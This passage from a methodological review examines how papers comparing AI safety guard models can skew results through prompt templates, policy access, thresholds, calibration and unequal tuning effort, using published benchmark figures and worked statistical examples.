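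With this set-up, Llama Guard 3 got its F1 of 13.1. If at least half of its flags were correct, that score means it caught only 7% to 7.5% of the violations, so it must have marked nearly everything as safe.

This set-up is reasonable because Llama Guard accepts custom categories, and a customer with a list of company rules would probably try adding one first. Hoover and colleagues also published the full prompt, so anyone can check or improve it.

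This setup is open to criticism because Llama Guard learned to recognise kinds of harmful content, each with a short description, and a heading that covers dozens of unrelated business rules is very different. The 14 standard categories also stayed in the list, although some DynaBench policies explicitly allow content that those categories might forbid, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. This could cause false alarms, but missed violations were clearly the larger problem.

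An alternative would be to run Llama Guard 3 once for each rule and flag the conversation if any run finds a violation. Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard with one category at a time to get its score for each category. Hoover and colleagues themselves split policies into single rules when they had GPT-4o label their training data, because they held that general language models judge best one rule at a time. Running Llama Guard 3 this way would take about ten passes per conversation and would not test whether it can apply many rules at once, which is part of what DynaBench tests. It might also fail, since most of the rules are unrelated to safety. Without such a run, it is unknown whether 13.1 is the best score Llama Guard 3 could get.

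In the same table, GuardReasoner scored 22.0 on DynaBench with its usual written reasoning and 51.1 without it. On six ordinary safety test sets, reasoning instead raised its average from 75.1 to 81.5. A team that followed GuardReasoner's normal procedure would therefore have understated its performance on DynaBench by 29 points. Hoover and colleagues reported both rows, and DynaGuard leads in either case.

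### Removing a component to make a comparison fair

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) made deeper changes to a competitor. The paper's system protects AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It predicts which tools could lead to harm at the next step and hides them from the agent. It also blocks actions that it predicts will have unsafe results.

One of the rivals, RL-Guard, has a critic model that checks each action the agent proposes and makes the agent try again if the action looks unsafe. It also gives the agent "reflection hints", presumably advice about what went wrong. Wang and colleagues removed the hints for what they called "a fair and controlled comparison". They wanted every defence to work from outside, without interfering in the agent's reasoning.

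Removing the hints makes sense for testing how well purely external defences work, because it eliminates another difference between the tools. But a user who installs RL-Guard gets the hints too. The rule that a defence must not interfere with the agent's reasoning also fits SafeMCP's design and excludes part of RL-Guard's.

The table shows results on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Safety is the share of all runs that ended without an undetected risk, and utility is the share in which the agent completed the task.

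| Agent | Defence | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | RL-Guard without hints | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | SafeMCP | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RL-Guard without hints | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SafeMCP | 0.94 | 0.42 |

RL-Guard's main weakness here is low utility, especially with GPT-4o. The hints would probably help with this, since an agent that knows why its last action failed has a better chance of finding an acceptable one. The ToolEmu results contain only one RL-Guard row per agent, so they don't show how removing the hints affected utility. A second row for the complete tool would have shown this while keeping the controlled comparison.

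The change was probably not careless, because two members of the SafeMCP team, Lichao Wang and Chi Harold Liu, also co-wrote RL-Guard and knew it well. SafeMCP discloses the change, though only in an appendix.

### Giving rivals the same policies

In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave some competitors the information that their own guard had. RePolicy reads the full record of an agent's actions, selects the relevant policies from a library of 30, and judges whether the agent behaved safely. The team gave DynaGuard the same candidate policies in its usual input format.

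On six benchmarks, the four-billion-parameter DynaGuard averaged an F1 of 76.5, and RePolicy, at the same size, averaged 88.2. DynaGuard had access to the same rules, so missing policy information cannot explain the gap. Other differences might explain it, such as RePolicy's training on more than 14,000 agent records with labelled policies. The comparison is still much more informative than one with WildGuard, which averaged 37.3 but learned to judge chatbot conversations under a fixed policy.

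Jiang and colleagues did not treat general models this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and eight others the same prompt, which contained the agent's record but no policies. The models had to list any violated clauses, although the prompt contained no clauses, and return an empty list if they could not identify any.

RePolicy's average score is 4.0 points higher than that of Claude, the best external model at 84.2. Part of that lead could come from RePolicy's policy library. Cutting the library from 30 policies to 10 lowered RePolicy's score by about 4.6 points on one benchmark and 3.2 on another, but by roughly a point or less on the other four. These figures do not directly apply to Claude, which has not trained with the library and may already know many of the rules. Running Claude with the policies in its prompt would show how much of the lead comes from RePolicy's training.

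Even the policy-aware competitors may not have been treated equally. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 accepts custom criteria, but the paper's description of its input mentions only a general criterion about agent behaviour. The team also limited the recorded actions Granite Guardian could read to 6,500 tokens, while DynaGuard could read a transcript of 30,000 tokens. Granite Guardian averaged 40.2.

The effect of input format can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. Jiang and colleagues presented the agent's record to the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as a chatbot's response, but to the eight-billion-parameter version as a user's prompt. On AgentHazard, where all 2,653 records are harmful, the models' F1 scores imply that the smaller one flagged about 7% of the records and the larger one about 30%. The difference in format could explain some or all of that gap.

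### How far the wording can move a score

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a smaller change to the input than the cases above, varying only the template. Young ran five guards on 1,445 prompts with seven templates: those of Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, Nvidia's Nemotron and a tool called PromptGuard, plus a minimal generic one. Each score is the guard's accuracy, the percentage of prompts it labelled correctly.

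| Guard | With its own template | Lowest of seven | Highest of seven | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

Qwen3Guard ranks first and Granite Guardian second with every template, but the order below them varies. ShieldGemma ranks third with four templates, fourth with one and last with two. A new guard that scored 65% on these prompts could be anywhere from 16 points ahead of ShieldGemma to 4 points behind it, depending on the template its developers chose for ShieldGemma.

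No guard did best with its own template, and two did worst with it. This is weak evidence against the rule that authors should use the template a competitor's developers recommend. If all seven templates were equally good for every guard, there would still be a 46% chance that none of the five guards did best with its own. Some of the differences are also about as small as ordinary variation between runs. In Young's main experiment, which used prompts specific to each model, the same five guards scored within 0.8 points of the figures in the second column. ShieldGemma's gain of six points with PromptGuard's template is stronger evidence against the rule.

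How Young read the answers may also have affected the results. The guards generated text, and a set of parsing rules turned it into labels. Google scored ShieldGemma from probabilities instead, so even the row for ShieldGemma's own template departs from the recommended procedure. The rules could not recognise a verdict in 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from the combination of guard and parsing rules, although anyone who reads verdicts from generated text would face the same problem.

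### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

A new prompt can raise a score by helping a model tell harmful texts from harmless ones, or by making it more likely to call any text harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. They tested chat models that can refuse a request, but the same calculation works for a guard if flagging a text is treated as the equivalent of refusing a request.

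The method starts from the hit rate H, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. Two quantities follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability (d′) is higher when the model separates the two kinds of request better. The criterion (c) measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

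Changing c alone can affect a guard's F1. In an invented example, a mixed test set contains 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts.

| | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | d′ | c | F1 on the mixed set | F1 on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 | 67.9 | 91.4 |
| Prompt B | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 58.9 | 96.5 |

The guard tells harmful text from harmless text equally well with both prompts, but prompt B lowers its score by nine points on the mixed set and raises it by five on a set of only harmful prompts, like HarmBench's. An author could therefore make a competitor look better or worse by choosing between these prompts.

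Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague, explicit and very explicit versions, and the very explicit ones also stated what to do in doubtful cases. They ran 13 models on the same requests under these prompts, then calculated partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the effects of the other factors.

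| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |
| Choice of model | 0.914 | 0.942 |

The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. Discriminability (d′), which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, varied less, and the direction of the change differed between models. Between the vague and the most explicit prompts, the average criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.363, where a lower value means a model refuses more readily, while average d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with exactly these average values would refuse 80% of harmful requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of harmless ones instead of 4.6%.

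The study is limited evidence about guard models. A guard is trained for one narrow task, often with one template, so an unfamiliar prompt might confuse it in ways that it wouldn't confuse a general chat model. Three of the 13 models were expensive to run, so the team tested them on only 28 to 30 requests each. The team also counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, although either may be a good response to a harmful request.

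ShieldGemma's accuracy may have jumped in Young's experiment simply because PromptGuard's template made it flag more prompts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 935 were harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 64.7%, slightly higher than ShieldGemma's with its own template. In Young's main experiment, ShieldGemma passed 94% of the harmless prompts but caught only 45% of the harmful ones, so flagging more would probably have raised its accuracy. Young reports only overall accuracy for the seven templates, so the results cannot show whether PromptGuard's template made ShieldGemma better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just more likely to flag prompts.

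Llama Guard's AUPRC on OpenAI's test set rose from 0.837 to 0.872 when categories and examples were added to its prompt. AUPRC depends only on how the texts are ranked, so the additions must have changed which texts Llama Guard scored as most harmful, not just how readily it flagged them. Telling a guard what counts as a violation can therefore change its ranking in a way that a general instruction to be stricter does not. If a competitor's prompt has only made it too strict or too lenient, researchers can correct much of the error by moving its threshold, but a new threshold will not make up for a policy that the guard never received.

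## Thresholds and operating modes

Changing a guard's threshold requires no retraining or new prompt, but it can change F1 by more than the gap between most competing guards. The invented figures below show one guard at three thresholds on a test set of 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 10 | 90.9% | 50% | 0.645 |
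| Middle | 170 | 60 | 73.9% | 85% | 0.791 |
| Low | 190 | 240 | 44.2% | 95% | 0.603 |

The counts give F1 directly:

F1 = 2 × harmful prompts caught / (harmful prompts in the test set + prompts flagged)

For the middle row, F1 is 2 × 170 / (200 + 230) = 0.791. The guard ranks the prompts in the same order at every threshold, so its AUPRC is the same in all three rows. A competitor with an F1 of 0.70 would score below this guard at the middle threshold and above it at the other two.

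The best threshold also varies between test sets. When a test set's labels follow a more permissive policy, fewer of the flagged prompts count as harmful, so a higher threshold does better. Choosing a separate threshold for each test set can therefore give a guard a higher average score than any single threshold would.

### ShieldGemma's optimal F1

*ShieldGemma* calls its best-threshold scores "optimal F1" and reports them only for models that output probabilities. Finding the best threshold requires the test set's labels. The guard in the example would get an optimal F1 of 0.791, whatever threshold its developers recommend.

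Choosing the threshold this way inflates the score, because the highest of many slightly noisy scores tends to be too high. With well over a thousand texts and only one threshold to choose, this probably adds a point at most. The score benefits more from a threshold that adapts to each test set's policy and share of harmful texts. WildGuard, which Google's team treated as a label-only model, got neither benefit.

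The headline lead of 4.3 points therefore comes from comparing ShieldGemma at its best threshold with WildGuard at its default setting. ShieldGemma trails by 1.4 points on ToxicChat, so the whole lead comes from OpenAI Moderation, where ShieldGemma is 10.0 points ahead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes WildGuard as overly restrictive on that set, and a higher threshold can reduce this kind of mismatch.

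*Safety Reconstructed* runs both models at a threshold of 0.5 and also computes AUPRC for both, which allows a more even comparison. The table averages the results over the same two test sets.

| Measure | ShieldGemma (9B) | WildGuard | ShieldGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 in *ShieldGemma*: best threshold against default labels | 75.8 | 71.5 | 4.3 |
| F1 in *Safety Reconstructed*: both at 0.5 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 2.0 |
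| AUPRC in *Safety Reconstructed* | 84.4 | 84.5 | −0.1 |

About half of the lead disappears when ShieldGemma's threshold can't be chosen, and the two models rank texts equally well. The one-half figure is approximate because the two teams may have prompted ShieldGemma differently. But Google's AUPRC scores for ShieldGemma also average 84.5 on these sets, which suggests that prompting made little difference to how well it ranks texts.

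One argument for reporting optimal F1 is that a customer with enough labelled data could get close to it by tuning the threshold. Google's team criticised guards with yes-or-no output because customers cannot adjust them, and recommended that ShieldGemma's users choose thresholds for their own purposes. However, WildGuard's weights are public, so a customer could read its probabilities and tune it too.

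Google's team did not apply its rule to every model that outputs scores. For OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat, it used the copied F1 of 25.4, which cannot be the service's best if the AUPRC of 58.8 is right. When F1 never exceeds some value F, precision P at recall R has a ceiling:

P ≤ F × R / (2R − F), for R above F/2

If the service's best F1 were 0.254, its AUPRC could be at most about 0.32. An AUPRC of 0.588 requires a best F1 of at least 0.46. The two scores came from different teams, which may have used different versions of the service or the test set, but the service's best F1 was almost certainly far above the 0.254 in the table.

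### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

The Qwen Team's starred average of 90.0 on English prompts uses loose mode for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and strict mode for the other five test sets. The table gives the largest model's averages recomputed with the same mode for every test set.

| Test sets | Strict only | Loose only | Better mode each time | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | PolyGuard, 87.0 |
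| English responses | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 | WildGuard, 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 81.5 | 78.6 | 85.1 | PolyGuard, 68.4 |
| Chinese responses | 85.9 | 85.3 | 87.1 | NemoGuard, 63.0 |

Qwen3Guard leads on three of the four rows in either mode. On the fourth, English prompts, it falls behind PolyGuard when it has to keep to one mode. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, drops from 88.1 to about 84.7 in either mode, below both WildGuard (85.8) and PolyGuard. This makes the Qwen Team's claim that this version rivals or exceeds guards more than ten times its size much weaker for English prompts.

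The Qwen Team explains that benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis has strict labels, so counting "controversial" texts as unsafe suits it, while OpenAI Moderation is more permissive. The team's report describes the method in its table captions and gives the scores for both modes, so anyone can recompute the averages.

This is a good reason to offer two modes. A company usually knows whether its policy is strict or permissive, and the modes differ by 15 points on Aegis and 14 on ToxicChat. With gaps that large, a small labelled sample would probably have led to the same choices on those sets, so luck explains little of the 90.0.

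The same reason applies to the competitors, but each of them got only one setting for all seven sets. *Safety Reconstructed* gives some idea of what WildGuard might have gained from a second setting. On OpenAI Moderation, WildGuard and NemoGuard have the same AUPRC, 85.2, but at a threshold of 0.5 WildGuard's F1 is 72.6 and NemoGuard's is 77.5. On ToxicChat, WildGuard has the higher AUPRC but the lower F1. If a higher threshold raised WildGuard's F1 to NemoGuard's level on both sets, its average in the Qwen Team's table would rise from 85.8 to about 87.4. That is above Qwen3Guard's average in either single mode, but well below 90.0.

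The Qwen Team also tested the effect of the third label, "controversial", using a four-billion-parameter model from an earlier stage of training. A version trained without the label averaged 85.8 on the English prompts. The version with it averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when the better mode was used each time. The whole gain therefore came from switching between modes. The two-label version had only one setting, so the experiment does not show whether using two thresholds on its probability of "unsafe" would have worked as well.

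Nvidia's first Aegis guard also has two settings, called defensive and permissive. In the GuardReasoner paper, Liu and colleagues list them in separate rows as competing models. The two settings have simple averages of 79.8 and 78.6 on the six prompt sets. Taking the better score on each set, as the Qwen Team did for its own model, would give an average of 81.5.

Later papers sometimes configure Qwen3Guard less favorably than its developers did. *Safety Reconstructed* uses only strict mode, which it describes as the highest-performing variant. On ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, two of the six sets in its F1 average, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 68.9 and 68.5, while the Qwen Team had measured 82.8 and 81.3 in loose mode. Substituting those two scores would raise Qwen3Guard's average from 82.8 to 87.2, above the 84.9 of the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. Using loose mode on all six sets would raise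 the average less, because it does worse on some sets of responses, but it might well still have put Qwen3Guard ahead.

### A cut-off chosen for a competitor

Authors sometimes choose a threshold that favours a competitor's tool, as Inan and colleagues did for Microsoft's Azure service. The results on their own test prompts are in an appendix. The last row is a calculation for comparison, which assumes that the test prompts have the same share of harmful examples as the full data set.

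| Tool | Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.5 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4 | Its own label | 71.7 | 94.7 | 81.6 |
| Azure | Best of six cut-offs | 78.8 | 51.5 | 62.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 87.4 | 25.0 | 38.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.5 | 81.7 | 21.9 | 34.6 |
| Flagging every prompt | – | 48.4 | 100 | 65.2 |

Azure scores 23 points higher than OpenAI's service, but only Azure had a cut-off chosen for it. OpenAI's service caught a quarter of the harmful prompts with few false alarms, which suggests that its cut-off of 0.5 was much too high for this data. Flagging every prompt would have raised its F1 by 26 points, even though its AUPRC of 76.4 shows that it ranked the prompts far better than chance.

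Inan and colleagues chose Azure's cut-off for average precision, a way of computing AUPRC, and a different cut-off might have given Azure a higher F1. Llama Guard's lead over Azure is so large that this probably doesn't matter. The low F1 scores of OpenAI's service and Perspective matter even less to the paper's argument, because the main tables compare those services by AUPRC.

### Why 0.5 is not a neutral setting

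*Safety Reconstructed* defends a shared threshold of 0.5 on the practical grounds that customers often do not know what share of their traffic is harmful, so they cannot tune a threshold properly. But a score of 0.5 means the same thing for two guards only if both are well calibrated. A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

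Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 data sets. They sorted each guard's verdicts into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

All nine guards had average errors above 10%, which the team considered poor. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, 14.4%, but its error ranged from 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. The first Llama Guard did better on OpenAI Moderation, with an error of 9.0%, but its error on HarmBench was 68.1%. HarmBench has only harmful prompts, so Llama Guard's mistakes there must all have been misses, many made with high confidence. Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on WildGuardTest with confidence above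 90%.

*Safety Reconstructed* repeated such measurements on newer models in 2026. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error, 8.8%, compared with 10.9% for WildGuard, 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 19.8% for the smallest ShieldGemma. Such errors can distort a comparison made at a fixed threshold. On SafeRLHF, the smallest ShieldGemma ranked the responses well, with an AUPRC of 90.9, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 26.2. Flagging every response would have given an F1 of about 67, since about half of them are harmful.

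A shared threshold of 0.5 favours guards whose scores are centred there. LLaDA-Guard was trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and its score was designed so that 0.5 is the natural dividing line. It has the best average F1 in its paper's table but only the fifth-best AUPRC. Its lead in F1 benefits only customers who will never adjust the threshold.

Even for a perfectly calibrated guard, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the guard's best F1, not 0.5. Flagging one more prompt adds 1 to the denominator of the F1 formula given earlier. If the prompt has probability p of being harmful, flagging it also adds 2p to the numerator on average, so F1 rises as long as 2p is greater than the current F1. For example, a perfectly calibrated guard with a best F1 of 0.8 should flag every prompt it scores above 0.4.

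Some calibration methods, such as temperature scaling, leave the comparison unchanged. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which makes its probabilities less extreme. It does not move any text across the 0.5 threshold or change the ranking, so F1 at 0.5 and AUPRC stay the same.

Contextual calibration changes verdicts by dividing each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label when the input is empty or meaningless. With two labels, this is the same as replacing the 0.5 threshold with the probability of "unsafe" that the guard gives an empty input. In tests by Liu, Huang and colleagues, the first Llama Guard gave a single space a 75.5% probability of being safe, so its threshold would become 0.245. WildGuard gave it 99.5%, so its threshold would become 0.005.

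The method needs no labelled data, but it would be a risky way to set a competitor's threshold. It lowered the average calibration error on prompts by at most 2.9 points for five of the six guards tested, and it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

### Comparing guards at similar settings

AUPRC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so using it would have prevented most of the problems above. But it also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless prompts. A high AUPRC can also hide a bad default threshold, as with the smallest ShieldGemma's 90.9 on SafeRLHF. Reporting AUPRC together with F1 at the recommended setting would show readers both how well a tool could perform and how well it performs out of the box.

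Another option is to fix the false-alarm rate, for example at 2% of harmless prompts, and compare how many harmful prompts each guard catches. Each guard gets its own threshold, and the comparison accounts for false alarms, which customers care about. This method requires many harmless examples. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests have none, and Aegis has only 126, so a 2% limit there allows two or three false alarms.

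The uncertainty is easy to underestimate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee for a threshold set on m separate safe examples to produce a false-alarm rate of q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true false-alarm rate ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With 800 safe examples and 95% confidence, the error margin is 4.8 percentage points, so a target false-alarm rate of 2% guarantees only that the true rate is below 6.8%. Cutting the margin to one point would take more than 18,000 examples. The margin is a worst-case bound, and the typical error here is around half a point. The paper also points out that controlling false alarms does not by itself limit missed harms.

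Papers that report F1 can set each guard's threshold on validation data and keep it fixed during the test. This prevents a guard from benefiting from a threshold that happens to suit the test set, but it has to be done for every guard. *PGuard* did it for only two of its rivals, and gave its own model separate thresholds for prompts and responses, and for text with and without images. If the validation data come from the same source as the test set, the threshold will also adapt to that source's policy, which is fair only if all the guards get the same opportunity.

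Copying one guard's calibrated threshold to another is no substitute for calibrating each guard separately. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The thresholds that kept false alarms at 2% differed by more than a factor of three, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another model's threshold. Although this is not a safety task, the same problem arises for any classifier with its own scale of scores.

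*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes three ways to turn an acceptable level of risk into a threshold. The simplest is to use the risk level itself as the threshold, which works only if the probabilities are accurate. The second is to choose a threshold that meets the risk limit on calibration data, and the third adds a statistical safety margin to that choice. The margin makes a guard more cautious, so if only one guard in a comparison had it, the results would reflect the difference in settings as well as any difference in ability.

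Guards that return only labels need different treatment, but there are fewer of them than papers suggest. When a model's weights are public, researchers can calculate a score from the probabilities of its two label words, as Google's team did for ShieldGemma and Liu, Huang and colleagues did for WildGuard. Wang and Li write that Qwen3Guard's text output prevents tuning a threshold on such scores, but *Safety Reconstructed* reports AUPRC for all three sizes of the model. Access to probabilities can also change for hosted services. Inan and colleagues could not get probabilities from GPT-4 in 2023, but Google's team read the probability of the first word of its output the following year.

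When a service returns only labels, the fairest approach is to adjust the new guard to match the service's operating point. In Inan and colleagues' appendix, for example, GPT-4 caught 94.7% of the harmful prompts and, given the data set's proportions, falsely flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard caught 86.4% and falsely flagged about 11%. Llama Guard has the higher F1 score (87.2 against 81.6), but a customer who cares most about missed harms might prefer GPT-4. Lowering Llama Guard's threshold until it also caught 94.7%, and then counting its false alarms, would show which is better at that level of caution.

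## Unequal tuning effort

Authors usually know their own method well and spend a long time adjusting it, but they may run each competitor only once. This difference in effort can make their method score higher even when a competitor is equally good and nobody has made a mistake.

### How extra trials create a lead

Suppose a team tries n configurations of a method and keeps the one with the highest score. Treat the scores as independent draws from one distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that a single configuration scores x or less. The best configuration scores x or less only if all n of them do, so

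P(best ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)ⁿ

For example, suppose only one configuration in 100 scores above x, so F(x) = 0.99. A team has a 1% chance of exceeding x with one trial and a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 40%, with 50 trials.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score depends only on the mean, the standard deviation and n.

| Configurations tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 2 points |
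|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

With a standard deviation of 2 points, a method that gets 50 trials therefore has an expected lead of 4.5 points over an equally good rival that gets one, slightly more than ShieldGemma's reported lead over WildGuard. It also has a 50/51 (98%) chance of winning, because each of the 51 configurations is equally likely to be the best. In general, the probability that a method with n trials beats an equally good rival with m trials is n / (n + m), whatever the shape of the distribution.

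The first few trials matter most. If the rival also got ten trials, the expected gap would shrink from 4.5 points to 1.4.

Real comparisons are usually less lopsided than this because a competitor's recommended settings are not a random draw. If those settings score one standard deviation above the mean, the expected gap falls to 2.5 points. Similar configurations also tend to get similar scores, so 50 trials may help only as much as a far smaller number of independent ones. However, a search that learns from earlier trials can do better than random draws.

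The gain from tuning also depends on how sensitive the method is to its settings. In Young's experiment with seven prompt templates, the best template improved ShieldGemma's accuracy by six points over its own template, but Qwen3Guard's by only one. Skipping this search therefore lowers a sensitive competitor's score much more than a robust one's.

### Better settings and lucky scores

The winning configuration may be better than the others, or it may have had a lucky run. Luck can come from the random numbers used in training or from the particular examples in the validation set, the data on which the team compares configurations. If quality and luck are independent and both follow normal distributions, then

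real share of the gain = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of luck)

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.6 points for quality and 1.2 for luck. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, and the real share is 2.56 / 4, or 64%. Of the 4.5 points gained from 50 trials, about 2.9 come from better settings and 1.6 from luck.

Testing the chosen configuration on fresh data removes the 1.6 points on average. The other 2.9 points remain, and a customer who installs the tool with those settings will benefit from them. But they still distort a comparison of methods, because a similar search might have improved the competitor just as much. A separate test set therefore corrects for lucky scores but not for unequal tuning effort. If a team picks its configuration on the test set itself, its score includes both the 1.6 and the 2.9 points.

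### Scores at different budgets

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that authors report how good a method's best configuration is likely to be after one trial, two trials and so on. Their method needs no extra experiments. A team that has already tried some random configurations can estimate the expected best of n as

expected best of n ≈ Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

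The sum runs over the observed validation scores v. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The bracket uses F(x)ⁿ again to give the probability that the best score is exactly v.

If five trials scored 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78, the formula gives 74.0 for one trial, 75.6 for two and 77.2 for five. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that such estimates are biased and tend to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises because the formula allows the same trial to count twice. In this example, the average best score over all pairs of different trials is 76.0 instead of 75.6.

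These curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network to sort film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network did better with larger budgets. After all 50 trials, the best scores were 39.8 for logistic regression and 40.5 for the neural network. A paper could truthfully report either method as better, depending on the number of trials.

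Giving both methods the same number of trials does not necessarily make the comparison fair. A trial of the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while a trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. A team could run 25 trials of logistic regression in the time one trial of the network takes. Dodge and colleagues also point out that people have learned good settings for popular methods from years of use, which a trial count doesn't include. They doubt there is a simple way to make such a comparison fair, and mainly ask authors to report what they did.

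The curves can also give a rough estimate of unreported tuning effort. Dodge and colleagues estimated how many random trials each of four models in a 2018 paper would need to reach its published score on the SciTail task. The estimate was 2 for the simplest baseline and 20 for the paper's own new model. With more tuning, all four models exceeded their published scores, and their ranking changed with the budget. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the estimate was 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor. These estimates depend on the range of settings searched, and the original developers may have used intuition to reach their scores faster.

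In 2018, readers could rarely check tuning effort. In a random sample of 50 papers from a language-processing conference that year, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

### Older methods that caught up

Researchers in several fields have found that properly tuned old baselines matched or beat newer methods. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) reports this result for the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997. It compares the LSTM with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. An automatic tuner adjusted all three, using about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The scores below are perplexities on a standard set of news text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower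 is better.

| Model | Earlier published score | Score after tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 (24 million) |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 (24 million) |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 (24 million) |

The LSTM went from last to first. Some of its improvement may come from structural changes, since Melis and colleagues also varied its depth and other features. But the highway network improved by only 3.2 points under the same treatment, and Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly. They called this "nearly unavoidable during model development".

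They also measured how much of the gain was luck. When they retrained the best configurations with new random seeds, the validation scores picked by the tuner were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. Random variation between runs was roughly 0.4 points of perplexity, so luck explains very little of the LSTM's ten-point improvement.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. They gave every variant the same network architecture and tuned each one separately by random search on each of four data sets. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the version from the original GAN paper. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics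 processor, which helps explain why researchers proposing new methods seldom tune competitors this thoroughly. Lucic and colleagues acknowledged that random search favours variants with fewer settings, but considered this fair because users face the same problem.

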